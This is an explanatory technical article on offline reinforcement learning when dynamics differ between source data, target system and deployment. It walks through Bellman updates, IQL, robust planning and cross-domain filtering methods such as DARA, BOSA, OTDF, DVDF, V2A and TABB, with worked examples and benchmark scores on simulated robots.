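# Train-time and test-time robustness of offline reinforcement learning under changed dynamics

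## What robustness to changed dynamics means for a policy learned offline

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to choose, usually by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot act while it learns and must derive a decision rule, or policy, from a fixed set of recorded experience. This suits robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it ties the policy to the system that produced the recordings. The policy may be wrong from the start if most of the recordings come from a simulator that misrepresents the real robot. A policy that was right may also stop working if the robot later wears out. Robustness to changed dynamics can mean protection against either problem, and a method that protects against one may not protect against the other.

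### States, values and the Bellman update

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, which for a walking robot means its joint angles and velocities. The controller picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. $P$ is called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

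A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, where the return is the sum of discounted rewards $\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ over all steps $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

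For the best possible policy, the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that comes next. Used as an instruction for improving an estimate, this condition becomes the Bellman update:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

A learning algorithm learns from single transitions, so it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the Bellman target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.

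Although the update trains one estimate on another, repeating it converges because $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (2021) defines a $\gamma$-contraction as a map of a metric space to itself with Lipschitz constant $\gamma < 1$, which means that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most $\gamma$. Take two tables of Q values whose largest disagreement is $D$, and update both. The reward is the same in each and cancels. The two maxima over next actions differ by at most $D$, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves at most $\gamma D$. So there is exactly one table that the update leaves unchanged, and every starting guess converges to it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 500 updates cut the initial error to under 1% of its original size. This guarantee assumes exact updates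 of a table and does not automatically carry over to a neural network, which only approximates each update.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline dataset is a list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ produced by some behaviour policy, which is often unknown. When a network learns from such data, the maximum in the Bellman target tends to overestimate values, because it ranges over all actions, including those never taken in that state, whose values the network can only extrapolate. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The maximum will then be 1 with probability 1,023/1,024. The next update passes this error back to the preceding states. An online learner would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier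 work in which ordinary algorithms diverged even on data from an expert.

Some remedies hold the policy close to the behaviour policy. Others, such as conservative Q-learning, push down the values of unfamiliar actions. In-sample learning avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions at all. Its best-known form is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced. The ideal would be a maximum over only those actions in the support of the behaviour policy, meaning the actions to which it gives positive probability. IQL approximates that maximum with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. It trains two functions in alternation:

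$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss for $V$ is ordinary squared error, and $V(s)$ settles at the average value of the recorded actions. Above 0.5, the loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so $V(s)$ rises towards the value of the better actions. If the data contain two actions equally often, one worth 0 and one worth 10, $V(s)$ settles at $10\tau$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the in-support maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. But the optimisation gets harder as $\tau$ rises, and they used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes. In the two-action example, those settings give 7 and 9, below the maximum of 10.

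IQL's separate $V$ function keeps lucky transitions from inflating an action's value. If an action leads to an outcome worth 10 eight times in ten and to an outcome worth 0 otherwise, its true value is 8, but a 0.9 expectile fitted directly to those outcomes would be about 9.7. IQL instead takes the expectile over actions only and uses the squared error in $L_Q$ to average over next states. Once the values have settled, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$, where a larger $\beta$ favours the better actions more strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that a policy can improve on its data without an explicit maximum over unsupported actions.

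In 2021 IQL roughly matched conservative Q-learning on walking robots, with a total score of 692.4 to conservative Q-learning's 698.5 over nine datasets, and clearly beat it on mazes. IQL is still used as a baseline. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) ran six established algorithms on newly generated data and judged IQL the most consistent, although AWAC, another weighted-imitation method, averaged 72.8 on the ant mazes to IQL's 48.6.

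These measures protect against unfamiliar actions but not against misleading next states. If a recorded $s'$ came from a robot with different dynamics, the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ is wrong even for an action that appears many times in the data.

### Three dynamics and two kinds of robustness

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning across mismatched systems, defines the basic setting as one with plenty of data from a source domain and little from a target domain, the system that the policy is meant to control. The two domains share states, actions, rewards and starting conditions, and differ only in their dynamics, $P_{\text{src}}$ and $P_{\text{tar}}$. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the deployment environment, the target system as it is when the policy runs. In the paper's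 example, a robot arm learns from an imperfect simulator (source) and from recordings of the real arm (target). The arm's parts then degrade, and its dynamics drift away from those in the recordings.

A policy has train-time robustness if it performs well in the unchanged target domain despite being trained on source data with different dynamics. It has test-time robustness if its performance drops only slightly when the deployment environment differs from the target domain.

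An example with a single decision shows the difference between them. A robot can take a long stride, which is worth 10 if the robot lands upright and 0 if it falls, or a short stride, which is always worth 7.

| Dynamics | Chance that the long stride succeeds | Value of the long stride | Value of the short stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 10 | 7 |
| Target | 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
| Deployment | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

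The long stride's estimated value from source data is 10, but its true value in the target is 8. Mixing in a few target recordings hardly helps: with ten source transitions for each target transition, the pooled estimate is still 9.8. A method with train-time robustness would remove this error, but the decision would stay the same because 8 is still higher than the short stride's 7. (If the target probability had been 0.6, the uncorrected estimate would have led to the wrong choice and earned one point less.) The corrected policy therefore takes the long stride, which is the right choice in the target but earns 5 at deployment, where the short stride would have earned 7. Better estimates of the target cannot fix this, because the corrected estimate was already exact.

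The short stride is the safe choice, but it scores 1 point less in the target. If the robot becomes worn with probability $q$ and otherwise stays unchanged, the long stride scores $8 - 3q$ on average, so the short stride is better only when $q$ exceeds one third. Robust planning methods don't require $q$, which is useful when it is unknown, but they can sacrifice average return unnecessarily when $q$ is small.

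The clean score is a policy's score in the unchanged target domain, and degradation is the percentage of that score lost under a perturbation. The long stride has a clean score of 8 and a degradation of 37.5%, while the short stride has a clean score of 7 and no degradation. A robot that stood still for a guaranteed reward of 1 would also have no degradation, so degradation is hard to interpret without the clean score.

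Terms for robustness vary across the field. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts testing-time robustness, where the training data are clean and the disturbance comes later, with learning from corrupted data for use in a clean environment. Others, including Qiao and colleagues in their survey of earlier work, call resistance to such corruption "train-time robustness". *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) tests a typical case by adding random noise of one standard deviation to 30% of the transitions. Plain imitation of the recorded actions lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, while EDAC and MSG, then among the leading offline algorithms, proved vulnerable. Data from a source domain pose another difficulty, because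 they describe a different machine accurately and consistently and so may contain no outliers to find.

### Planning for the worst case

The usual way to get test-time robustness is to plan against a whole collection of possible dynamics. The collection, or uncertainty set, surrounds the nominal dynamics $P^o$, usually those that produced the data. In the notation of Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

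$$\mathcal{U}_\sigma(s,a) = \big\{P : \rho\big(P,\,P^o(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le \sigma\big\}$$

where $\rho$ is a measure of distance between probability distributions, such as total variation or the Wasserstein distance, and $\sigma$ is the radius. The robust Bellman operator replaces the expected value of the next state by the lowest expected value that any member of the set allows:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\sigma Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\sigma(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

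With a radius of zero, this is the ordinary update. In the stride example, let $\sigma$ be the largest change in the probability of success that the planner allows for. The set centred on the target gives the long stride a robust value of $10(0.8-\sigma)$, so the short stride becomes the better choice when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.1. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the set reaches the deployment environment, and the long stride's robust value is 5, which is what the robot would earn there by using it. A planner with that radius would also choose the short stride if wear turned out to be slight. If the long stride's probability of success at deployment were 0.75, this choice would earn the robot half a point less than the long stride.

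The centre of the uncertainty set matters as much as its radius. A set around the source dynamics with radius $\sigma = 0.2$ has a worst case of 8, which is the correct target value, so it cancels the error from the source data but leaves no margin for wear. The radius must exceed 0.3 to make the short stride preferable and reach 0.5 to include the deployment environment. One radius can therefore cover both source-data error and wear, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone how much of it covers each.

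*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, with a more complete theory from Iyengar and from Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005. The contraction argument from the ordinary case carries over with one extra step. If two functions differ by at most $D$ everywhere, their lowest values over the same set also differ by at most $D$, so taking the worst case preserves the contraction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, for any compact uncertainty set, the robust operator is monotone, is a contraction, and has a unique fixed point.

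Theorists usually assume rectangularity so that this fixed point is the best achievable worst-case value. In its strictest form, the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, as in the formula above. Under this assumption, there is an optimal robust policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The assumption is strong for a machine because a worn knee affects every step in a related way, whereas a rectangular set allows the worst dynamics to be chosen separately for each state and action, including combinations that no single worn robot would show. The resulting policy may guard against damage that cannot occur. Offline learning adds another difficulty because the operator takes a worst case over dynamics from which there are no recordings, and even $P^o$ is known only through samples.

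### Robots, datasets and scores

Nearly all experiments in this field use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The four most common are Hopper, which has one leg; Walker2d, which has two; HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; and Ant, which has four legs. The robots are rewarded mainly for moving forward. Researchers can run any policy in the simulator to measure its return, whereas a real system would need new physical trials for each policy.

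The recordings mostly come from D4RL, the benchmark of Fu and colleagues. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the "random" datasets come from a randomly initialised policy, and the "medium" datasets each contain a million transitions from a policy whose training was stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the transitions collected in training until the policy reached the medium level, about 200,000 for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the others. "Medium-expert" contains two million transitions, half from medium data and half from expert data. To simulate scarce target data, Qiao and colleagues keep a tenth of each D4RL dataset and add about a million source transitions. Lyu and colleagues allow only 5,000 target transitions for the walking robots.

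D4RL contains no changes of dynamics, so researchers make them by editing the robot's description file. A kinematic shift restricts how far certain joints can rotate, as if they had seized. A morphology shift resizes limbs or the torso. Qiao and colleagues use these alterations for their source domains:

| Robot | Kinematic shift (share of the joint's range that remains) | Morphology shift |
|---|---|---|
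| HalfCheetah | Back thigh joint (1/100) | Both thighs resized |
| Hopper | Joint between torso and thigh (1/1000), foot joint (2/5) | Torso resized |
| Walker2d | Right foot joint (1/100) | Right thigh resized |
| Ant | Both front hip joints (1/100) | Smaller front legs |

These changes are severe, closer to a broken part than to a slightly miscalibrated simulator. They also differ in kind from the stride example, in which wear only made bad outcomes more likely. MuJoCo's dynamics are essentially deterministic, so altering a joint changes which next state follows from a given state and action.

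The direction of the shift varies between papers, so the same kind of broken joint can be a source of misleading data in one experiment and damage after training in another. Qiao and colleagues use the altered robot as the source and the standard robot as the target, so the policy has to control the standard body after learning mostly from the altered one. Lyu and colleagues reverse these roles. Their benchmark grades kinematic and morphology shifts as easy, medium or hard, and also multiplies friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Qiao and colleagues use the same three grades to build deployment environments.

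Results come as normalized scores. With $J$ for the average return of a policy,

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J_\pi - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

so that 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a reference expert, which for the D4RL walking robots is a policy trained online with the algorithm soft actor-critic. Scores above 100 are possible. They are comparable only when the references are the same. D4RL is still the default benchmark, but it depends on versions of MuJoCo and of the Gym software that nobody maintains any more, and Younis and colleagues have released new walking-robot datasets on current software. Their experts earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A HalfCheetah policy that scores 100 on the old scale would get roughly 75 on the new one. They also warn that the same policy can follow different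 trajectories under different simulator versions, which amounts to a small, unplanned change of dynamics between training and testing.

Measured degradation also depends on the reference returns used for normalization. Suppose random actions return 200, the expert returns 1,200, and a policy's return drops from 1,000 to 700 when a joint seizes. Its raw return falls by 30%, but its normalized score falls from 80 to 50, a drop of 37.5%.

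## DARA, BOSA, IGDF and OTDF: correcting data that come from different dynamics

A recorded transition affects a value estimate through its Bellman target, $r+\gamma V(s')$. Suppose an action takes the source robot to $s'_{\text{src}}$ but would take the target robot to $s'_{\text{tar}}$, with the same reward. The source recording then shifts the Bellman target by

$$\gamma\,\big[V(s'_{\text{src}})-V(s'_{\text{tar}})\big]$$

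More source data cannot reduce this error, because every source recording of the action contains it. If the merged data contain ten source transitions for each target transition, a squared-error fit gives an estimate ten elevenths of the way from the correct value to the wrong one.

Ordinary offline methods don't correct the error because they only keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions. BCQ, an early offline algorithm, relies on the fact that in a deterministic system, data containing a state and action also show the only next state that can follow. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) point out in *DARA* that this no longer helps when the data come from another system. In their simplest test, the source is an open two-dimensional map and the target is the same map with an obstacle. A policy trained on the merged data failed to adapt to the obstacle because the source data included moves through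 the space it occupies.

Merging source data with target data can lower or raise a method's score. On Hopper's medium data, BCQ scored 54.5 with the full target dataset and 37.1 with a tenth of it. Adding source data from a Hopper with a different body mass to that tenth lowered the score to 25.7. But the same kind of addition raised conservative Q-learning's score on Walker2d from 42.9 to 80.0. In *Beyond OOD State Actions*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran conservative Q-learning on 18 such combinations, and source data raised its score in 12 and lowered it in 6. A good correction therefore has to remove misleading transitions and keep useful ones.

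### DARA: changing the rewards

DARA keeps every source transition and changes its reward. The change depends on how much likelier the recorded next state was in the source than it would be in the target:

$$r \leftarrow r-\eta\,\Delta r,\qquad \Delta r=\log\frac{P_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

A transition that is common in the source and rare in the target loses reward, and one that is likelier in the target gains some. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength. Since neither probability is known, DARA trains two classifiers to tell source data from target data. One, $q_{sas}$, sees the whole transition, and the other, $q_{sa}$, sees only the state and action:

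$$\Delta r\approx\log\frac{q_{sas}(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')}{q_{sas}(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{q_{sa}(\text{source}\mid s,a)}{q_{sa}(\text{target}\mid s,a)}$$

The subtraction removes differences in how often the two datasets contain the state and action. The robot in the previous section succeeds at its long stride with probability 1.0 in the source and 0.8 in the target. If the data hold ten source long strides for each target one, a successful long stride is 12.5 times as likely to come from the source as from the target. For a long stride whose outcome is unknown, the ratio is 10. Dividing 12.5 by 10 gives 1.25, which equals $1.0/0.8$, and $\Delta r$ is the logarithm of this, about 0.22.

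This penalty does not equal the error in the value. The source data overstate the value of the long stride by 2 points, but at $\eta=0.1$ DARA subtracts only 0.02, leaving an estimate of 9.98. This happens because Liu, Zhang and Wang maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected value of $\exp(\text{return}/\eta)$ in the target, and at small $\eta$ the exponential gives most of the weight to high returns that occur by chance. Converted back to points, the logarithm is also 9.98 for the long stride in the target, although the average return there is 8. Their analysis assumes deterministic dynamics, where chance does not affect the outcome. But under that assumption the true log-ratio is infinite wherever the source's next state cannot occur in the target, so the method depends on the classifiers' finite estimates. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics-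 and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison an implementation of DARA that also clips the penalty to between −10 and 10.

The results in the original paper were uneven. With DARA's rewards, BCQ's score on Hopper rose from 25.7 to 38.4, just above the 37.1 from the small target dataset alone. Conservative Q-learning's score on medium-expert data rose from 53.6 to 99.7, about the same as with the full target dataset. On medium-replay data, its score rose from 1.4 to 3.7, below the 9.6 from the small target dataset alone.

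### BOSA and IGDF: choosing which transitions to learn from

BOSA, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in *Beyond OOD State Actions*, leaves rewards alone and drops doubtful transitions from the value update. Its loss, with $y$ for the Bellman target, is

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\hat P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)>\epsilon\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

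The estimate $\hat P_{\text{tar}}$ comes from five models fitted to the target data alone. BOSA uses the lowest of their five probabilities, so it keeps a transition only if its probability exceeds the threshold under every model.

The last term pushes down the values of source actions, which the filter makes necessary. When BOSA drops a transition, its action remains in the data and the policy may still choose it, but its value is no longer trained toward a Bellman target, so the network could extrapolate a high value for it. BOSA also constrains the policy by requiring the average log-probability of its actions, under a model of the behaviour in the merged data, to stay above a second threshold. In the paper's tests, removing the filter reduced performance by around 20%. Removing the policy constraint caused a dramatic drop, and the paper concludes from this that unfamiliar actions are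 still the dominant problem even when the data come from two systems.

When trained on a tenth of the D4RL data plus source data, BOSA scored on average 25.6% below the best baseline trained on all the target data. BCQ, trained on the same merged data without correction, scored 50.1% below.

A threshold on probability cannot correct how often an outcome occurs in the data. In the stride example, a successful stride has a target probability of 0.8 and passes any sensible threshold. All the source successes therefore stay in the data at full weight, and the pooled estimate is still 9.8, except to the extent that BOSA lowers source values. The filter suits MuJoCo's nearly deterministic dynamics better.

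IGDF, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the probability model with a learned score. As Qiao and colleagues set it out, training takes a state and action from the target data and pairs them with the next state that really followed, and also with next states taken from the source data. Two networks turn the state-action pair and the next state into vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$, and the score is

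$$h(s,a,s')=\exp\big(\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s')\big)$$

Write $h^+$ for the score of the next state that really followed, and $h^-_1,\dots,h^-_n$ for the scores of the source next states. The contrastive loss is then

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{h^-_1+\dots+h^-_n}{h^+}\Big)\Big]$$

If the true next state scores 9 and a single source next state scores 1, the loss is $\log(10/9)$, or about 0.11. If the two scores are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training thus raises the score of next states that fit the target's dynamics.

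During value learning, IGDF ranks the source transitions in each batch by $h$, keeps the top $\xi$ percent and multiplies their squared errors by $h$. It keeps all target transitions. With this ranking, the user doesn't have to choose an absolute threshold. However, IGDF keeps the same share of source data even when the whole batch fits the target dynamics poorly, whereas BOSA's fixed threshold could reject all of it.

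### OTDF: ranking without a trained model

All three methods train networks to recognise the target's dynamics, and this gets harder as target data become scarcer. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, therefore compare the transitions directly. OTDF joins each state, action and next state into one vector $u$. It then looks for the cheapest way to move the whole source dataset onto the target dataset:

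$$\min_{\mu}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}C(u_t,u'_{t'})\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

Here $C$ is a cost, such as the distance between two vectors, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount of weight that goes from source transition $t$ to target transition $t'$. Every source transition sends out an equal share of the total weight, and every target transition receives an equal share. With the best plan $\mu^*$, a source transition's score is the negative of its own transport cost:

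$$d(u_t)=-\sum_{t'}C(u_t,u'_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Because the shares are equal, this differs from a nearest-neighbour search. Suppose two source transitions lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two target transitions lie at 0 and 10. The plan with the smallest total distance matches 0 to 0 and 1 to 10. The source transition at 1 gets a poor score even though a target transition lies only one unit away, because that target is already matched to the other source transition. A transition's rank therefore depends on what else the dataset contains.

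OTDF computes the plan once, before training, which takes less than five minutes for a million source transitions and about 5,000 target transitions. During training, it rescales the scores in each batch to lie between −1 and 0, keeps the top 80% of source transitions and weights each remaining squared error by $\exp(\hat d)$, where $\hat d$ is the rescaled score. The filter is fairly gentle, since it keeps most source transitions and gives them weights between about 0.37 and 1.

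A second change holds the policy near the target data. To the policy loss $L_\pi$ of the underlying algorithm, usually IQL, OTDF adds a term:

$$\hat L_\pi=L_\pi-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}}\big[\log\pi^b_{\text{tar}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi^b_{\text{tar}}$ is a model of the behaviour policy in the target data. Actions that are improbable under that model raise the loss. BOSA's constraint uses the merged data, in which source actions greatly outnumber target ones, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that this biases BOSA's policy towards the source.

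The OTDF experiments used whole D4RL datasets as source data and about 5,000 transitions from altered robots as target data. Over 36 tasks with altered body shapes, OTDF's total score was 1,274.3, compared with 816.8 for DARA, 808.7 for IGDF, 798.0 for plain IQL on the merged data and 646.3 for BOSA. With so few target transitions, DARA and IGDF barely improved on plain IQL, and BOSA did worse. OTDF had the highest total, but on Hopper with an altered body it scored below plain IQL in eight of nine tasks.

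### When similar transitions lead to different returns

The usual justification for these filters is a bound on how far one policy's return can differ between the two systems. In the form that Qiao and colleagues prove, with $r_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward,

$$\big|J_{\text{tar}}(\pi)-J_{\text{src}}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sup_{s,a}D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{src}}(\cdot\mid s,a),P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

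$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of it is 19,800 $r_{\max}$, while two returns can differ by at most 200 $r_{\max}$. Once the distance exceeds about 0.01 anywhere, the bound is therefore larger than any possible difference in return. In a deterministic simulator, the distance is 1 for any action that leads to even slightly different next states. The bound is thus a reason to prefer similar data, but it gives no usable guarantee for these robots.

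Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to judging source data by how similar its transitions are to those of the target. In their example, the target robot has a heavier upper body than the source robot. Both robots lift a leg to 0.2 metres at 45 degrees to the horizontal, so their transitions look alike. The lighter robot then makes a long jump and lands stably, while the heavier one topples forward. A filter that compares transitions would give the source transition a high weight, even though the same movement ends in a fall on the target robot.

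The example alone does not show that the source data cause harm, because a Bellman target contains only the reward and the value of the next state. If both robots reached exactly the same pose with the same velocities, the source recording would be correct for the target robot too, and $V(s')$ should reflect the coming fall. The source data can still cause harm in two other ways. $V$ may have been trained on source data, in which robots land safely from that pose. Or the two robots' next states may differ only slightly, such as by a small forward lean, but have very different values.

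Liu and Long tested for the second problem by replaying the states and actions of 10,000 source transitions in the target simulator to measure the true error in each Bellman target. On Walker2d with a restricted joint, the error fell as OTDF's transport distance grew, the opposite of what filtering by distance requires. On Hopper with an altered body, the error first rose with distance and then fell. These are only two tasks, but they show that transport distance can rank transitions badly.

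### DVDF and V2A: filtering for quality as well

DVDF, which Qiao and colleagues proposed before that objection appeared, starts from another weakness of similarity. A policy that falls over at once in both systems has nearly the same return in each, so the gap in the bound is almost zero and the policy is useless. They instead bound the distance from the best policy in the target. Their bound has a term for the difference in dynamics and another for how far the learned policy falls short, in the source, of the best policy that the source data support. DVDF accordingly scores each source transition for both:

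$$g(s,a,s')=\lambda\,h(s,a,s')+(1-\lambda)\,\text{Norm}\big(\hat A(s,a)\big)$$

The advantage $\hat A=Q-V$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. DVDF estimates it beforehand on the source data with Sparse Q-learning, an in-sample method that gave more accurate advantages than IQL in the paper's tests. $\text{Norm}$ rescales the advantage to between 0 and 1, and $h$ comes from IGDF or OTDF. With $\lambda=0.7$, DVDF keeps the better half of each source batch.

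In a test on Hopper, the source data combined half a million random transitions from the normal robot with half a million expert transitions from a robot with a larger head. IGDF, set to keep a quarter of the data, chose only the random transitions because their dynamics matched the target's. Its policy scored 39 in the target environment. DVDF kept some of both kinds, and its policy scored 67.

DVDF does not solve the problem of the heavier robot because it measures advantage in the source, where the high leg lift is an excellent action. Only the $h$ term could lower the action's score, but it may not do so because the two movements look alike.

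Another problem arises when the source data come from several machines, because a single advantage function then compares actions across systems with different achievable returns. Suppose the best return available from some state is 5 on one machine and 10 on another. Expert data from the weaker machine may look poor, even though no better action was possible there. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this value misassignment in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

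Their method, V2A, first works out which recordings share the same dynamics. A recurrent network $q$ reads a whole trajectory $\tau$ and summarises its dynamics in a vector $z$. A second network $p$ uses $z$ to predict each next state. Training alternates between the two networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(\cdot\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\Big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

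The sum rewards accurate prediction, and the last term keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution. V2A uses one $z$ for the whole trajectory because the machine does not change within a trajectory. It then learns $Q(s,a,z)$ and $V(s,z)$, so the advantage compares an action with what was possible on the same kind of machine. The rest follows DVDF, with $\lambda=0.6$.

In a HalfCheetah test, half the source data were expert recordings from the target robot and half were medium-quality recordings from a robot with restricted joints. DVDF kept many of the medium-quality transitions and scored 46, while V2A kept mostly expert transitions and scored 63.

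### TABB: comparing Bellman targets

TABB, the method of Liu and Long, asks how much a source transition would distort learning in the target. It encodes states as vectors $z_s$ and trains a predictor of the reward and next state, first on all the data and then on target data alone. It also trains a value function $V$ on target data alone. For each source transition $\xi$, the Target Bellman Mismatch is the difference between the recorded Bellman target and the predicted one:

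$$\text{TBM}(\xi)=\Big|\big(r+\gamma V(z'_s)\big)-\big(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat z'_s)\big)\Big|$$

Hats mark predictions. A large difference between next states does not matter if their values are equal, and a slight forward lean matters a great deal if it leads to a fall. Each source transition in a batch $\mathcal{B}$ then receives the weight

$$\omega(\xi)=\frac{\exp(-\text{TBM}(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'\in\mathcal{B}}\exp(-\text{TBM}(\xi'))}$$

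A transition with a mismatch of 2 gets about 0.14 times the weight of one with no mismatch. TABB down-weights source transitions but still computes their Bellman targets from the recorded next state, not the predicted one. It uses source transitions to train only $Q$, and trains the value function and policy on target data alone.

Liu and Long prove a bound on $\delta_{\text{tar}}$, the difference between the recorded Bellman target and the one that the same action would really produce in the target:

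$$\delta_{\text{tar}}(\xi)\le\text{TBM}(\xi)+(1+\gamma L)\,\varepsilon$$

The bound assumes that the predicted reward and next-state vector are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and that $V$ is $L$-Lipschitz, so moving a state vector by some distance changes its value by at most $L$ times that distance. Replacing the true reward by the predicted one then adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and replacing the next state adds at most $\gamma L\varepsilon$. The remaining difference is TBM. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these two errors total at most 1.09.

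The first assumption is the most demanding, because the predictor must be accurate even for source actions that the few target recordings do not cover, which is where source data are most valuable. The bound also takes $V$ as given. If the value function learned from 5,000 target transitions is poor, a small TBM means only that two Bellman targets agree under that function. The theorem concerns one transition at a time, so it does not bound the return of the final policy.

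The ablation leaves some doubt about how much the weighting contributes. Liu and Long's version without TBM is plain IQL on merged data, so it also drops TABB's rule that the policy learns only from target data. That rule clearly matters. When they kept the weighting but let the policy learn from source data too, the score fell from 64.6 to 23.4 on Hopper with restricted joints, below plain IQL's 58.7, and from 41.7 to 9.3 on HalfCheetah with a restricted joint. A version with equal weights and a policy trained only on target data would have isolated the effect of TBM.

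### Scores in the unchanged target

The table gives mean clean scores, calculated from the totals in each paper. OTDF uses whole D4RL datasets as source data, while the other methods use about a million source transitions.

| Method | Tasks | Target data | Mean score | Plain IQL on merged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTDF | 36, altered body shape | about 5,000 transitions | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| OTDF | 36, altered gravity | about 5,000 transitions | 32.2 | 22.9 |
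| DVDF with OTDF | 20, restricted joints | 10% of D4RL | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| V2A with OTDF | 24, four kinds of source robot mixed | 10% of D4RL | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| TABB | 12, altered body, joints or friction | 5,000 transitions | 48.7 | 27.2 |
| TABB | 8, simulated hand | 5,000 transitions | 56.7 | 37.6 |

The experiments in the table have different setups, so its rows can't be used to rank the methods. The OTDF and TABB experiments use the altered robot as the target, whereas DVDF and V2A use it as the source. The amounts of target data also differ more than they appear to in the table, since a tenth of a D4RL medium dataset is 100,000 transitions. With that much target data, OTDF alone averages 49.3 on DVDF's 20 tasks, barely above plain IQL, and loses most of the advantage it had in the tests with 5,000 transitions.

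Comparisons within a row are more reliable. DVDF raised IGDF's mean from 50.1 to 58.2 on the same 20 tasks. On mixed sources, V2A with OTDF reached 67.2, compared with 58.2 for DVDF with OTDF and 55.0 for OTDF alone. TABB's total on the 12 walking tasks was 29% higher than that of the strongest baseline, MOBODY, which uses a learned model to generate extra target transitions. Two tasks, Hopper with an altered body and Ant with altered friction, account for more than 60% of that lead.

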